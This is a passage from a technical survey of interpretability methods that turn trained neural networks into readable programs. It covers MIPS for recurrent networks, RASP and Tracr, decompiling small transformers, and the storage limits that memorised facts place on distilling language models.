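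The weights of even a tiny network usually look random. One reason is that rotating or stretching the hidden vector does not change the output if the weights applied to it change to compensate, so training from random weights settles on an arbitrary coordinate system. MIPS switches to coordinates in which the hidden numbers influence one another as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

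In one task, the network adds up the last five numbers it has read. Without this clean-up, MIPS produced a program with hard-to-follow updates such as $b-c-d-e+x+480$. With it, MIPS produced an equivalent program that is easy to follow, in which five variables hold the last five numbers, each passing its value to the next, and the output is their sum.

MIPS then looks for discrete values among the hidden vectors. If the vectors lie on a grid, it assigns whole numbers to the grid points. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can write them as $1.5k+0.2$ with $k = 1, 2, 4, 5$. If the vectors form $2^b$ tight clusters, it labels each cluster with $b$ bits. It tries every labelling and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 labellings for two bits and 40,320 for three, but about 21 trillion for four.

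The network's behaviour now fits in a table that gives the next state for each state and input. For bits, MIPS writes the table as a DNF formula or, if only the number of 1s matters, as a condition on their sum. For integers, it first tries a linear formula. If that fails, it tests every formula of up to six symbols built from a short list of operations, such as addition, absolute value and remainder. Finally, it puts the formulas inside a standard Python loop.

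### Binary addition, step by step

One benchmark task is to add two binary numbers, reading one bit of each at a time, starting with the lowest. The smallest network for this has a hidden state of two numbers, and its hidden vectors form four clusters. MIPS labels each cluster with two bits, one for the output bit the network has just produced and one for the carry.

There are four states and four possible pairs of new bits, so the table has 16 rows. The previous output bit makes no difference to the next state, and the order of the other three bits doesn't matter either. The table therefore reduces to four cases:

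| Number of 1s among the carry and the two new bits | Output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The output bit is the XOR of the three bits, and the new carry is their majority. With clearer variable names and the redundant lines removed, the program is:

```python
carry = 0
for x, y in zip(s, t):
    output.append(x ^ y ^ carry)
    carry = (x + y + carry) > 1
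```

To add 3 and 3, the program reads the bits 1, 1, 0 from each number, lowest bit first. The first pair gives output 0 and carry 1, the second gives output 1 and carry 1, and the third gives output 1 and carry 0. The result is 0, 1, 1, which is 6. This is the method children learn for adding on paper. MIPS found it in the network's hidden states without any example code.

Michaud and colleagues also rewrote the program by hand in Dafny, a language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it adds every pair of 10-bit numbers correctly. There are only about a million such pairs, so running the program on all of them would also have shown this. A proof is much more valuable for longer inputs. At any length, though, it applies only to the program, and the network could still make a mistake that no test has found.

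The programs aren't always this simple. For the AND of two bits, MIPS produced a program with a two-bit state and a six-term formula. Two of those terms only record whether an unequal pair of bits came after a pair of zeros, which never affects the answer. The network's hidden vectors presumably contain that distinction, so the program reproduces it even though a reader doesn't need it. Merging states that always lead to the same answers would remove it.

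### What MIPS solved

Michaud and colleagues wrote the 62 tasks by hand and kept only those that their recurrent networks could learn perfectly. MIPS solved 32 of them, and GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI described in January 2024 as its latest generation model, solved 30. Both solved 19 tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19.

| Part of MIPS responsible for the formula | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
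|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Boolean formulas | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Search over other integer formulas | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| None (MIPS not expected to succeed) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

More than half of the successes are linear, which includes simple tasks such as repeating the number from three steps back. MIPS is much weaker where the formula isn't linear or Boolean. Its 30 failures were:

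- **Arithmetic:** addition in bases 3 to 7, running sums modulo 4 to 8, and binary division by 3, 5 and 7.
- **Comparing and counting:** the smallest and largest number so far, the most frequent number (three versions), and the count of even numbers so far.
- **Recognising patterns:** balanced parentheses, palindromes, even numbers, perfect squares, and alternation in the last three or four bits.
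- **Others:** the parity of the last four bits, whether the number of bits read so far is odd, the difference between two absolute values, a simulated magnetic force, and dithering (turning shades of grey into black and white dots).

Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons why MIPS fails on some tasks. In some networks the hidden vectors are nearly discrete, but noise puts a few wrong integers in the table. A person could still guess the rule from such a table, but MIPS requires a formula that fits every entry, so it failed on the difference between absolute values. Other networks store information in continuous quantities, so there is no finite list of states to find, which is why MIPS failed on the tasks about the most frequent number.

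Many of the tasks MIPS failed on have short programs. MIPS depends on the network computing the rule in a simple way, but a network can learn a simple rule in a complicated way. For example, MIPS solved the running sum modulo 3 but not modulo 8, although the two formulas are equally short. The smallest network found for modulo 3 had one hidden number, while the one for modulo 8 had 67.

Michaud and colleagues compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo to learn whether the two approaches complement each other, and they say the benchmark can never show that MIPS is better than a language model. GPT-4 Turbo saw only a list of ten inputs and the matching ten outputs, not the network, and had three attempts to write code that solved the task. Many different rules fit ten numbers. Language models have also become far better at programming since January 2024, so the 13 tasks are weak evidence of what a current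 model would miss.

Solving a task here means answering the tests correctly, so it is a measure of accuracy. The networks also answer their tests correctly, so program and network agree on inputs of that kind. But a network that errs on one list in 100,000 would still pass a batch of 65,536 about half the time. The program would then add or count more accurately than the network, so it would not reproduce the network's behavior exactly.

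MIPS trained all the teachers to be as small as possible, and it's unclear how well the method would work on a network someone else trained for another purpose. Michaud and colleagues list larger networks, continuous variables and transformers as future work.

### A network designed to become code

*Deep Distilling* (Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin, 2021; journal version 2024) avoids messy weights by training a different kind of network, an "essence neural network", whose weights have regular patterns. It then condenses those patterns into code with loops, conditions and intermediate variables. Lin emphasises in *Distilling generalizable rules from data using Essence Neural Networks* that the code comes from the weights, not from a search through possible functions.

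Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are alive or dead, shows how weights can turn into a loop. Under the rule given in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020), a cell with two live neighbours keeps its state, a cell with three becomes or stays alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. If each of the eight neighbours has a weight of 2 and the cell itself has a weight of 1, the cell will be alive at the next step exactly when the weights of the live cells add up to 5, 6 or 7.

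In Conway's Game of Life, a cell is alive at the next step if twice its number of live neighbours, plus 1 if the cell itself is alive, is between 5 and 7. Two threshold neurons can test this, one that switches on at 5 and one that switches on at 8. A grid of 100 by 100 cells needs 20,000 of these neurons, but they all use the same nine weights, applied at different places on the grid. In Python, the eight equal weights become a loop that counts neighbours, the two thresholds become a condition, and the repetition across the grid becomes an outer loop. The code fits in a few lines and works on a grid of any size.

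The software for deep distilling does this by grouping neurons with related connections and choosing a loop for each group. Blazek and colleagues tested it on problems in arithmetic, computer vision and optimisation. It recovered the true rules exactly where they were known, as with cellular automata like the Game of Life. One of the harder problems was MAX-SAT, where the goal is to choose true or false values that satisfy as many of a list of conditions as possible. MAX-SAT is NP-hard, so there's no known fast rule to recover. They report that on such intractable problems the code resembled algorithms designed by people and did as well or better. They also report that it solved problems orders of magnitude larger than those in the training data.

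The code is equivalent to the essence network, so its fidelity is 100%. This result doesn't carry over to ordinary networks, because nothing in gradient descent from random weights makes two neurons have the same weights, even when they do the same job. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* found that convolutional networks just large enough to express the Game of Life's rule rarely learned it, and that reliable learning took many more parameters. The extra neurons leave even less of a repeated pattern to turn into a loop.

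One could train an essence network on an ordinary teacher's answers and then convert that network into code. The conversion would be exact, but the essence network would only approximate the teacher, so anyone using the code to explain the teacher would have to measure separately how closely the code matches it. This method would not use the teacher's weights.

### Writing a program from the outputs alone

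The remaining option is to ignore the weights and search for a program that gives the same outputs. *Using Program Induction to Interpret Transition System Dynamics* (2017) treats the process that generated the data as a black box and searches for a program in a LISP-like language that explains it. The paper applies this method to machine-learning models and autonomous agents.

The methods in recent work on program search could be applied to a network, though most of that work has other targets. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) tries to infer the behaviour of a hidden program from a few input–output pairs. It tests this by predicting the output for a new input, and the test programs can be of a different kind from those in training. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and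 Animal Learning*, use AI to discover models of how people and animals learn, because models written by hand don't capture the full richness of behaviour.

A neural network is in some ways easier to model with code than a hidden program or an animal, because researchers can run it on as many inputs as they want. A language model could propose code, compare the code's outputs with the network's, and revise the code. The final check needs new inputs because the code was fitted to the earlier ones.

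That guarantee holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the 300, so it would not rule out a mistake like the email network's. A language model shown this network's answers would probably recognise the task and write the usual pattern for an email address. The code would agree with the network on all 42,000 training and test strings but reject "25.net", which the network accepts. Because the program would describe the rule the network was supposed to learn, an auditor who read it would become more confident in the network. Weiss and colleagues found the mistake because they used the network's hidden vectors to decide which strings to try.

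Even agreement on every input wouldn't show that the program works the way the network does. For example, two programs can compute the sum of the last five numbers differently and always give identical outputs. One stores the five numbers and adds them up at each step. The other keeps a running total, adds each new number and subtracts the one it read five steps earlier.

Changing the hidden state can show which of these methods a network uses. If the network stores the last five numbers and adds them, an error in one of them disappears within five steps, when that number drops out, whereas an error in a running total affects every later answer. Likewise, if the binary addition network uses a carry, moving its hidden vector from a "carry 0" cluster to the matching "carry 1" cluster should change the next output bit.

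MIPS makes tests of this kind possible because each variable in its programs corresponds to something in the network's hidden state. Code written from outputs alone has no such link, so researchers can't tell what to disturb in the network until they find where it stores the program's variables, if it stores them at all.

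## Recovering programs from transformers

MIPS suits recurrent networks because they update one hidden state in a loop, which a Python loop can copy directly. A transformer instead processes all positions at once in a fixed number of layers, and each position receives information from other positions only through attention. A program that describes what a transformer does step by step therefore has to be written in a language built around these operations.

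### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed such a language in *Thinking Like Transformers* and called it RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program works with sequences, which have one entry per input position, and selectors, which are grids of true and false values showing which positions each position draws on. Every program starts with two sequences: `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

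This program counts how often each token occurs in the input:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same)
```

The first line of the program marks every pair of positions that hold the same token, and the second counts the marks for each position. For "hello" it returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

An attention head can average but can't count, so `selector_width` is shorthand for several steps. One way to do them is to put a marker at the start of the input and have every position select it too:

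```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==) or select(indices, 0, ==)
share = aggregate(same, indicator(indices == 0))
hist = 1/share - 1
```

| Line | Part of the transformer | Result for an "l" in "hello" |
|---|---|---|
| `same` | Attention pattern | Selects the marker and both l's |
| `share` | Averaging by the attention head | One of the three selected positions is the marker, so 1/3 |
| `hist` | Feed-forward layer, which handles each position separately | 3 − 1 = 2 |

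RASP excludes operations that a transformer can't perform. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, and a selector must evaluate each pair of positions separately. The number of attention steps that depend on one another therefore shows how many layers a program needs.

Weiss and colleagues also trained a transformer on a harder counting task, for which they had written a RASP program. It reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention patterns resembled the program's selectors. But they had trained it to match those selectors, so the result shows that a transformer can run the program, but not that it would learn the program from ordinary training.

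### Compilers and constrained networks

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) goes in the opposite direction, compiling RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler represents the program as a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It then turns each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head and each position-by-position operation into a feed-forward block, and arranges these in layers. Every variable gets its own dimensions. For example, a program that computes the share of tokens so far that are "x" compiles to a network with 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and two for the variables the program computes.

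These networks are useful for testing interpretation methods because the right answer is known. Several groups have recovered programs from Tracr's networks, but this is easier than recovering them from trained networks, which usually spread each variable over many dimensions.

In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained modified transformers whose variables and attention choices are discrete, so the trained network converts directly into code. Like deep distilling, this requires a specially designed network. To explain an ordinary transformer this way, one would first have to train a constrained student on its answers.

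### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from transformers that were not designed to be readable. They translate the whole network into a very long program, delete most of its lines, and replace the rest with simple named operations where they can. Their dialect of RASP, D-RASP, keeps the graded attention weights of a real transformer instead of using RASP's true-or-false selectors.

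**Translation.** At each position, the first layer receives the sum of a token vector and a position vector. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so multiplying out the sums gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a line of code with its own table of numbers. A person can read the tables because their rows and columns stand for tokens or positions. One table might show that position 40 gives most of its attention to position 39.

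Later layers work the same way, with one variable for every route that information can take through the network. With four heads, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and each head needs a line for every pair of variables. The program has 56 lines for a network with one layer of four heads, and 16,201,616 lines for a network with four such layers.

Layer normalisation doesn't fit this scheme because it divides each vector by the spread of its entries. This divisor depends on all the contributions to the vector at once, so their effects can't be separated. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a constant. They prove that the long program exactly reproduces the network if this replacement changes nothing. If the replacement changes the network's answers too much, the method fails.

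**Pruning.** The method gives every connection an adjustable switch. Turning a switch off replaces the connection's signal with a learned constant, which carries no information about the input. Training minimises the KL divergence between the original and pruned outputs, plus a penalty for every connection that stays on. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method prunes in three rounds, removing first connections between whole components, then individual routes through them, and finally single terms of the attention scores. It also tries to split each feed-forward layer into functions of one variable, which are easier to read.

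**Simplification.** The method tests whether each remaining table or function can be replaced with an entry from a small library, such as "key equals query", "key is one position before the query" or "keep only the largest entry". It keeps a replacement if the program still agrees with the network often enough. It pushes the numbers in the other tables towards zero or other whole numbers, and a person then has to interpret these tables from heat maps.

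Huang and colleagues measure fidelity on inputs of up to 150 tokens and count decompilation as successful if fidelity reaches 90%. This standard is strict because an input counts as a match only if the program agrees with the network at every scored position. If an answer has 100 tokens and errors are independent, the program must match about 99.9% of single tokens to match 90% of whole answers.

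### What the programs look like

The teachers are small GPT-2-style transformers with one, two or four layers and up to four heads per layer. Huang and colleagues trained each one from scratch on a single task. The tasks were 11 algorithmic problems, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, for which the network has to list the symbols that may come next.

| Task | Layers, heads per layer | Lines | Fidelity after pruning | Fidelity of final program |
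|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 1, 4 | 3 | 98% | 99% |
| Most frequent letter | 4, 4 | 3 | 98% | 100% |
| Sorting numbers | 1, 1 | 5 | 95% | 90% |
| Copying numbers without repeats | 2, 1 | 7 | 92% | 94% |
| Counting from one number to another | 1, 4 | 10 | 90% | 92% |
| Counting from one number to another | 2, 4 | 11 | 94% | 86% |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 2, 2 | about 20 | 92% | 80% |
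| Three interleaved majority votes | 4, 1 | 7 | 97% | 97% |
| Parentheses nested up to depth 4 | 1, 2 | 4 | 100% | 99% |
| Parentheses nested up to depth 12 | 4, 2 | 14 | 92% | 99% |

The best example is the task of finding the most frequent letter, where the program shrinks from 16 million lines to three. One line averages the tokens seen so far, which gives each letter's share of the input. Another uses these shares as scores, and the last picks the letter with the highest score. The single-layer network leads to the same program.

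Two of the final programs fall below the 90% standard. They count as successes because their pruned versions passed, but the simplified code that a person would read matches the network less well.

The number of lines also makes the programs look simpler than they are, since one line can contain a large table. One program for copying text has nine lines, but one of them uses a table with more than 16 million entries, because its rows and columns stand for combinations of three tokens. Across all the published programs, library entries replaced only 34% of the attention tables, 30% of the output tables and 19% of the feed-forward functions, and a person has to interpret the rest.

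### One program line by line

In the copying task, the input is a start marker, some numbers without repeats, and a separator. The network has to write the same numbers again and finish with an end marker. With clearer variable names, the recovered program is:

```
1  s1 = select(key position == query position - 1)
2  previous = aggregate(s1, token)
3  s2 = select(key's previous == query's token)
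4  following = aggregate(s2, token)
5  scores = project(following)
6  bias = fixed preference for the end marker
7  prediction = softmax(scores + bias)
```

Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6, 9, and the network has already written 14 and 23.

- **Lines 1 and 2** describe a head in the first layer. Each position selects the one before it and stores that token. In the input, the position of 23 stores 14, the position of 6 stores 23, and the position of 9 stores 6.
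- **Lines 3 and 4** describe a head in the second layer. The current token is 23, so the head selects the position that has stored 23 and copies its token, which is 6.
- **Line 5** gives 6 a high score.
- **Line 6** matters only when no number has a high score. This happens after 9, because the token that follows 9 in the input is the separator.
- **Line 7** turns the scores into probabilities, and 6 comes out on top.

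Under a special rule in line 3, the separator selects the position that has stored the start marker. That position holds 14, so the copy begins with the right number. The program has no feed-forward step. Researchers had already found this pair of heads in language models and named it an induction head, but here the pipeline recovered it automatically.

The reported percentages for this program are hard to reconcile. The final program copies practically all test strings correctly, and the network gets more than 99% right, so they should agree on roughly 99% of strings. The reported agreement is 94%. Perhaps the figures come from different samples.

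The program for parentheses up to depth 4 resembles the histogram program. Its attention head averages over all tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening parentheses, closing parentheses and the start marker. The start marker occurs once, so its share serves as a unit for counting. The program allows another opening parenthesis if the share of opening parentheses minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the marker's share. After three opening parentheses, the difference is 3/4 and the limit is 4/4, so the program allows a fourth. After four, the difference and the limit are both 4/5, so it doesn't allow a fifth.

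This rule acts as a six-state machine, with one state for each depth from 0 to 4 and one for strings that have already failed. But Huang and colleagues had no library entry for the feed-forward function that applies it, so they inferred the rule from the function's outputs on sample inputs. The code specifies exactly which information reaches the function, but the description of what the function does is a human interpretation of those samples.

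### Longer inputs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) is one source of the conjecture that a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. If the conjecture holds because such networks run short programs, decompilation should work on networks that generalise to longer inputs and fail on the others. Huang and colleagues tested this by training networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and evaluating them on inputs of up to 150.

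| | Tasks where the best network generalised | Of these, decompiled | Tasks where no network generalised | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The pattern is strong, though three of the nine languages are too easy to provide much evidence about it. Their programs use no attention, because either the current symbol alone determines what may follow or every symbol is always allowed.

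The transformers did not generalise on three algorithmic tasks: parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. MIPS recovered a short program for binary addition from a recurrent network, so the difficulty isn't inherent to that task. Binary addition can be done with a loop that carries one bit forward, which suits a recurrent network much better than a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

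In the five languages where a network generalised but decompilation failed, replacing layer normalisation with a constant changed the network's answers too much. For one of these languages, theory predicts that no program exists in a closely related version of RASP. But another is the language of parentheses nested up to depth 3. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the program for depth 4 would produce a program for it, so that failure must come from the method or the particular network.

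The test could also be biased towards the expected result. If a network gives erratic answers on long inputs, a short program can't match them, even if the network runs a simple program on short inputs. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond 100. When they required agreement only up to 50 tokens, three of the six could be decompiled. So the bias explains some of the failures, but the other three networks seem to use a complicated method even where they get the answers right.

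Retraining with different random starting weights weakens the pattern further. For each of the eight tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design. On the interleaved majority votes, none of the ten generalised, but two could be decompiled. On copying text without repeated pairs of tokens, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

The method works best on networks that do their task correctly, which are the ones an auditor least needs it for. A failed decompilation is a reason for suspicion, but it provides no example of a mistake and doesn't show what the network does instead. Extracting a state machine from the email network, by contrast, revealed a string that the network wrongly accepted.

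Each of these networks learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a short RASP program, but think parts of one might be. The logic circuits for classifying tweets came from pretrained language models, and their fidelity was only about 70%.

### Programs from sparse circuits

Huang and colleagues look for the few important connections after training. In work published in November 2025, OpenAI instead trained weight-sparse transformers, forcing most weights to be zero during training. Each neuron then has few inputs, so the part of the network behind one behaviour, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in Python code, can be a small graph. To turn that graph into a program, someone still has to work out what its neurons compute together.

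*Symbolic Circuit Distillation*, a small project that an individual developer announced on Hacker News in January 2026, tries to automate this last step. It starts from OpenAI's circuits for two behaviours, closing quotations and tracking bracket depth. The software trains a tiny network of ReLU neurons to match the circuit on every input in a limited set, typically sequences of five to ten tokens from a small alphabet. It then searches for a Python program built from a few hand-written templates, such as counters, toggles and small state machines. For quotations, a toggle could start at "outside" and switch at each quotation mark.

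In the final step, an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, looks for an input on which the Python program and the tiny network differ. It either finds one, which rules the program out, or proves that none exists in the set of inputs.

As with MIPS's program for binary addition, testing every input would work as well as a proof, since four possible tokens give only about a million sequences of length ten. The proof depends on the tiny network matching the circuit, and exhaustive testing can confirm that match only if the set of inputs is small enough. The proof also doesn't cover the step from the full transformer to the circuit. If the circuit leaves out something the transformer uses, the Python program will too.

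The proof also does not cover longer inputs, as its developer points out. On sequences of ten tokens, a counter that stops at 10 gives the same answers as an unbounded one. The solver would accept either, so the templates and the search order determine which one it returns.

### Several programs for one network

The same ambiguity affects every method that judges a program by its answers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can have several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms.

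Their own example is deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. One program can sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Another can look for duplicates, since ten numbers from 1 to 10 without a duplicate must include them all. As with the two ways of summing the last five numbers, fidelity can't distinguish these programs.

In practice, the decompiled programs also vary between networks trained from different random weights. All ten networks for the most frequent letter led to the same program, although pruning had left seven different graphs. The seven decompiled networks that copy text without repeated pairs led to four different programs. The program can also change during training. After 3,300 steps, one copying network looked up the last two tokens separately, using attention alone. By the end of training, it first combined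 three tokens in a feed-forward layer, but it copied no better.

Some of the variation comes from the method, because pruning with a different penalty can keep or drop a minor line of the program. Huang and colleagues repeated the pruning with several penalties for 21 networks. For ten networks, every run that passed 90% fidelity gave the same program. For 17 networks, including those ten, each graph either contained the published graph or was part of it.

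Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what that algorithm is. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour, then compare internal activations to check whether a network is closer to its own variants than to the other network. If the two networks use the same algorithm, this should be true only about half the time, and the score is close to 1. If it is always true, the score is 0.

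They tried this on six hand-written RASP programs for the list task, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 network variants of each. Variants of the same program scored high. Pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and sorting programs scored 0.01 with counting programs. So the test distinguished programs that fidelity can't. It also distinguished two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task where earlier researchers had found different circuits by hand.

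The same test could help choose between two recovered programs. Tracr could compile each program into a network, and the teacher should score higher with the one whose algorithm it shares. A low score would be harder to interpret, because a trained network may hold extra information that a compiled one lacks. For an ordinary teacher, one would also have to identify the components that don't affect its behaviour before making variants.

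Inputs from outside the task can provide simpler evidence. The recovered copying program looks up which number follows the current one. Another program could count the numbers it has written and copy the one at the next position in the input. The two programs agree on every list without repeats, but not on 14, 23, 14, 9. After writing the first 14, the lookup program finds both 23 and 9, while the counting program copies 23.

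Changing an activation also tests whether the network uses the lookup or counts places on ordinary inputs. Suppose we overwrite what the first head stored at the position of 6, replacing 23 with 9. If the network uses the lookup, it should no longer output 6 after 23, but if it counts places, its output should not change.

Pruning alone can't settle the question, because it shows only that the remaining parts are enough to produce the answers. The original network might contain both the lookup and the place counter, and the penalty on connections would then favour keeping just one. Switching off the lookup heads in the original network would show whether it can still copy without them.

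## Language models and memorised facts

The small transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled each learned one procedure, such as copying or sorting, that can be written in a few lines of code. A language model also stores facts, such as where people were born and when battles took place. No procedure can work out these facts, so any program that gives the same answers as the model has to contain them.

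### How many bits the facts take

Suppose a model can answer $N$ questions, and each answer is one of about a million equally likely possibilities, so each takes about 20 bits to specify. Almost every list of answers then needs a program about as long as the list itself, or about $20N$ bits, as with Boolean functions that have no regularity. The same limit applies to written descriptions of circuits and decision trees.

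*Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates how much a model can hold, using controlled datasets of facts such as "USA, capital, Washington D.C." It finds a limit of about 2 bits per parameter, even after rounding each parameter to 8 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters can therefore store

$$7 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 1.4 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits},$$

or 700 million facts of 20 bits each. A program that reproduces all of them takes up at least 1.75 gigabytes, as much as 1,750 books of a million characters each. A circuit needs at least 235 million gates of fan-in two, since it takes about 60 bits to specify one gate's type and its two inputs. At one gate per second, reading it would take more than seven years.

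Allowing the student to get 1% of the facts wrong reduces its minimum length by only about 1.4%. The input distribution matters much more. If 99% of the questions concern the same million facts, a student can reach 99% fidelity by storing only those, which takes about 2.5 megabytes.

Giving the student access to a public encyclopedia doesn't solve the problem either, because a faithful student must reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher gets one fact in ten wrong, in unpredictable ways. Recording which answers are wrong, and what the teacher outputs instead, takes about 2.5 bits per fact, or more than 200 megabytes in total.

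The figure of 2 bits per parameter depends on the experiment. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random data and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 for random labels in tiny transformers, the smallest of which memorised about 4,900 bits. For 7 billion parameters, these figures give between 0.7 and 3.2 gigabytes, and a program of either size would be too long for anyone to read.

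All three figures are capacities, so a model may store less. Real facts are also partly predictable. For example, a person's name is a clue to their birthplace, and a program can use this to store facts in less space. But there are plenty of facts to fill a model's capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

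Facts are only part of what a model learns. Morris and colleagues separate the information a model holds about its particular training data from what it holds about the process that generated the data. They call the second part generalisation, which is the part a short program might capture.

### Separating the memory from the program

Boix-Adserà considers decision trees and very small circuits "almost certainly insufficient" for distilling a large language model, because of the information the model memorises. Boix-Adserà suggests four other kinds of student but gives no algorithm for finding any of them.

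| Student | What a person could read | What would stay unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| A large memory, and a circuit that can read only a limited part of it and has few active gates on any input | The active gates behind one answer, if each stands for a concept | The circuit as a whole; any memory entries that are not in words |
| A key-value memory and a small program in RASP or another language | The whole program, and any single entry written in words | The memory as a whole; any keys that are vectors |
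| A large circuit in which many nodes match human concepts | The named nodes and the logic that connects them | The unnamed nodes; the circuit as a whole |
| Readable logic in place of the upper layers, with the original lower layers kept | The last steps of the computation | How the lower layers turn text into the features that these steps use |

A key-value memory stores one entry for each key, like a dictionary. To answer "In which country was Marie Curie born?", a program could look up her birthplace, find Warsaw, then look up Warsaw's country and find Poland. If it answered "France" instead, a reader could check whether an entry was wrong or the program had looked up the wrong thing. Boix-Adserà expects this kind of debugging to be one benefit of distilling language models.

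However, a short program does not guarantee a readable student. The program `return memory[prompt]` is one line long, and it matches the teacher perfectly if its memory holds the teacher's answer to every prompt. A definition of this target class would therefore have to limit what an entry may contain. Otherwise an unwanted behaviour, such as a different answer whenever a certain phrase appears, could be stored as one entry among hundreds of millions. The program must also turn ordinary text into keys, so that "the woman who discovered radium" and "Marie Curie" lead to the same entry. Recognising such equivalences is a large part of what a language model learns.

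Sparse activity makes individual answers easier to follow. If a circuit has a million gates but only 50 are active on a given sentence, a reader can trace those 50. Another sentence may activate a different 50, so checking the circuit's behaviour in general is still a lot of work.

For a circuit built from concepts, Boix-Adserà proposes taking them from a dictionary or a more trusted language model. Their names can still be misleading, as in the rule "nose and ears and legs" for one breed of dog. Someone would have to test whether each node responds to the concept it is named after.

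### Simple rules for the next token

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how often simple rules match what a transformer predicts. The main experiments used a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. Another transformer, with 1.4 billion parameters, was trained on Wikipedia.

Each rule uses up to seven of the most recent tokens. It keeps some, drops others and replaces others with a wildcard that matches anything. It then finds every place in the training data that fits this pattern and counts which tokens came next. For the text "Roxy loved to" in one story, a rule kept the full stop before the name, replaced "Roxy" with a wildcard and kept "loved to". The rule and the transformer both predicted "play", although the story continued with "climb".

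There are several hundred such rules. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's own.

| | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for each prediction, chosen by comparison with the transformer | 79% | 68% |
| One fixed rule: use the longest recent context, up to seven tokens, that occurs in the training data | 56.7% | 43.9% |

The percentages show how often the rule and the transformer have the same top prediction. Only the fixed rule is a student in the usual sense, because choosing the best rule requires running the transformer first. Choosing among several hundred rules can also convey more than eight bits about the transformer's output, so some of the matches come from the choice itself. Nguyen acknowledges the difference by calling the rules descriptions rather than explanations, since an explanation would predict in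 advance which rule applies.

With longer contexts, the best rule's whole probability distribution also moved closer to the transformer's, so the higher figures aren't just the result of having many rules to choose from. The average distance on TinyStories fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The rules worked best on predictions that changed little when Nguyen retrained the transformer with the data in a different order.

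These rules are structured much like Boix-Adserà's memory and program. Each pattern is short, but the counts come from a database that could have several billion rows for TinyStories alone. The rules lack a readable program that selects the pattern.

### Rules for attention features

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules inside GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They used sparse autoencoders, which express an activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary vector is called a feature, and researchers hope it stands for something recognisable. The rules state which features in a head's input activate a given feature in its output.

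Friedman and colleagues describe three kinds of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules** need two things in order, with anything in between. A Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
- **Absence rules** suppress a feature. "Montreal" followed later by "speaks" makes "English" less likely.
- **Counting rules** depend on how often something appears. One feature in the first layer tends to respond more strongly when the word "games" occurs several times.

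To find skip-gram rules, they used the head's weights to score pairs of input features. A pair scores well if the later feature directs attention to the earlier one and the earlier one activates the output feature. For each output feature, they shortlisted 10,000 pairs and ranked them, either by the weights alone or by their estimated effect on a small set of examples. The resulting description is an OR of pairs, so it predicts that the output feature is active if any listed pair occurs.

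They tested 100 features from each head and found that around 100 skip-gram rules per feature described a majority of them well. Some features needed far fewer. For one feature in the first layer, the single pattern "If" followed by "then" explained most of the behaviour. In higher layers, the rules fitted worse and each feature needed more of them.

The test was fairly easy because it left out weak activations. For each feature, it compared the 100 texts that activated the feature most strongly with 100 that did not activate it at all. The descriptions are also long in total, since the 14,400 sampled features would need about 1.4 million rules at 100 rules each.

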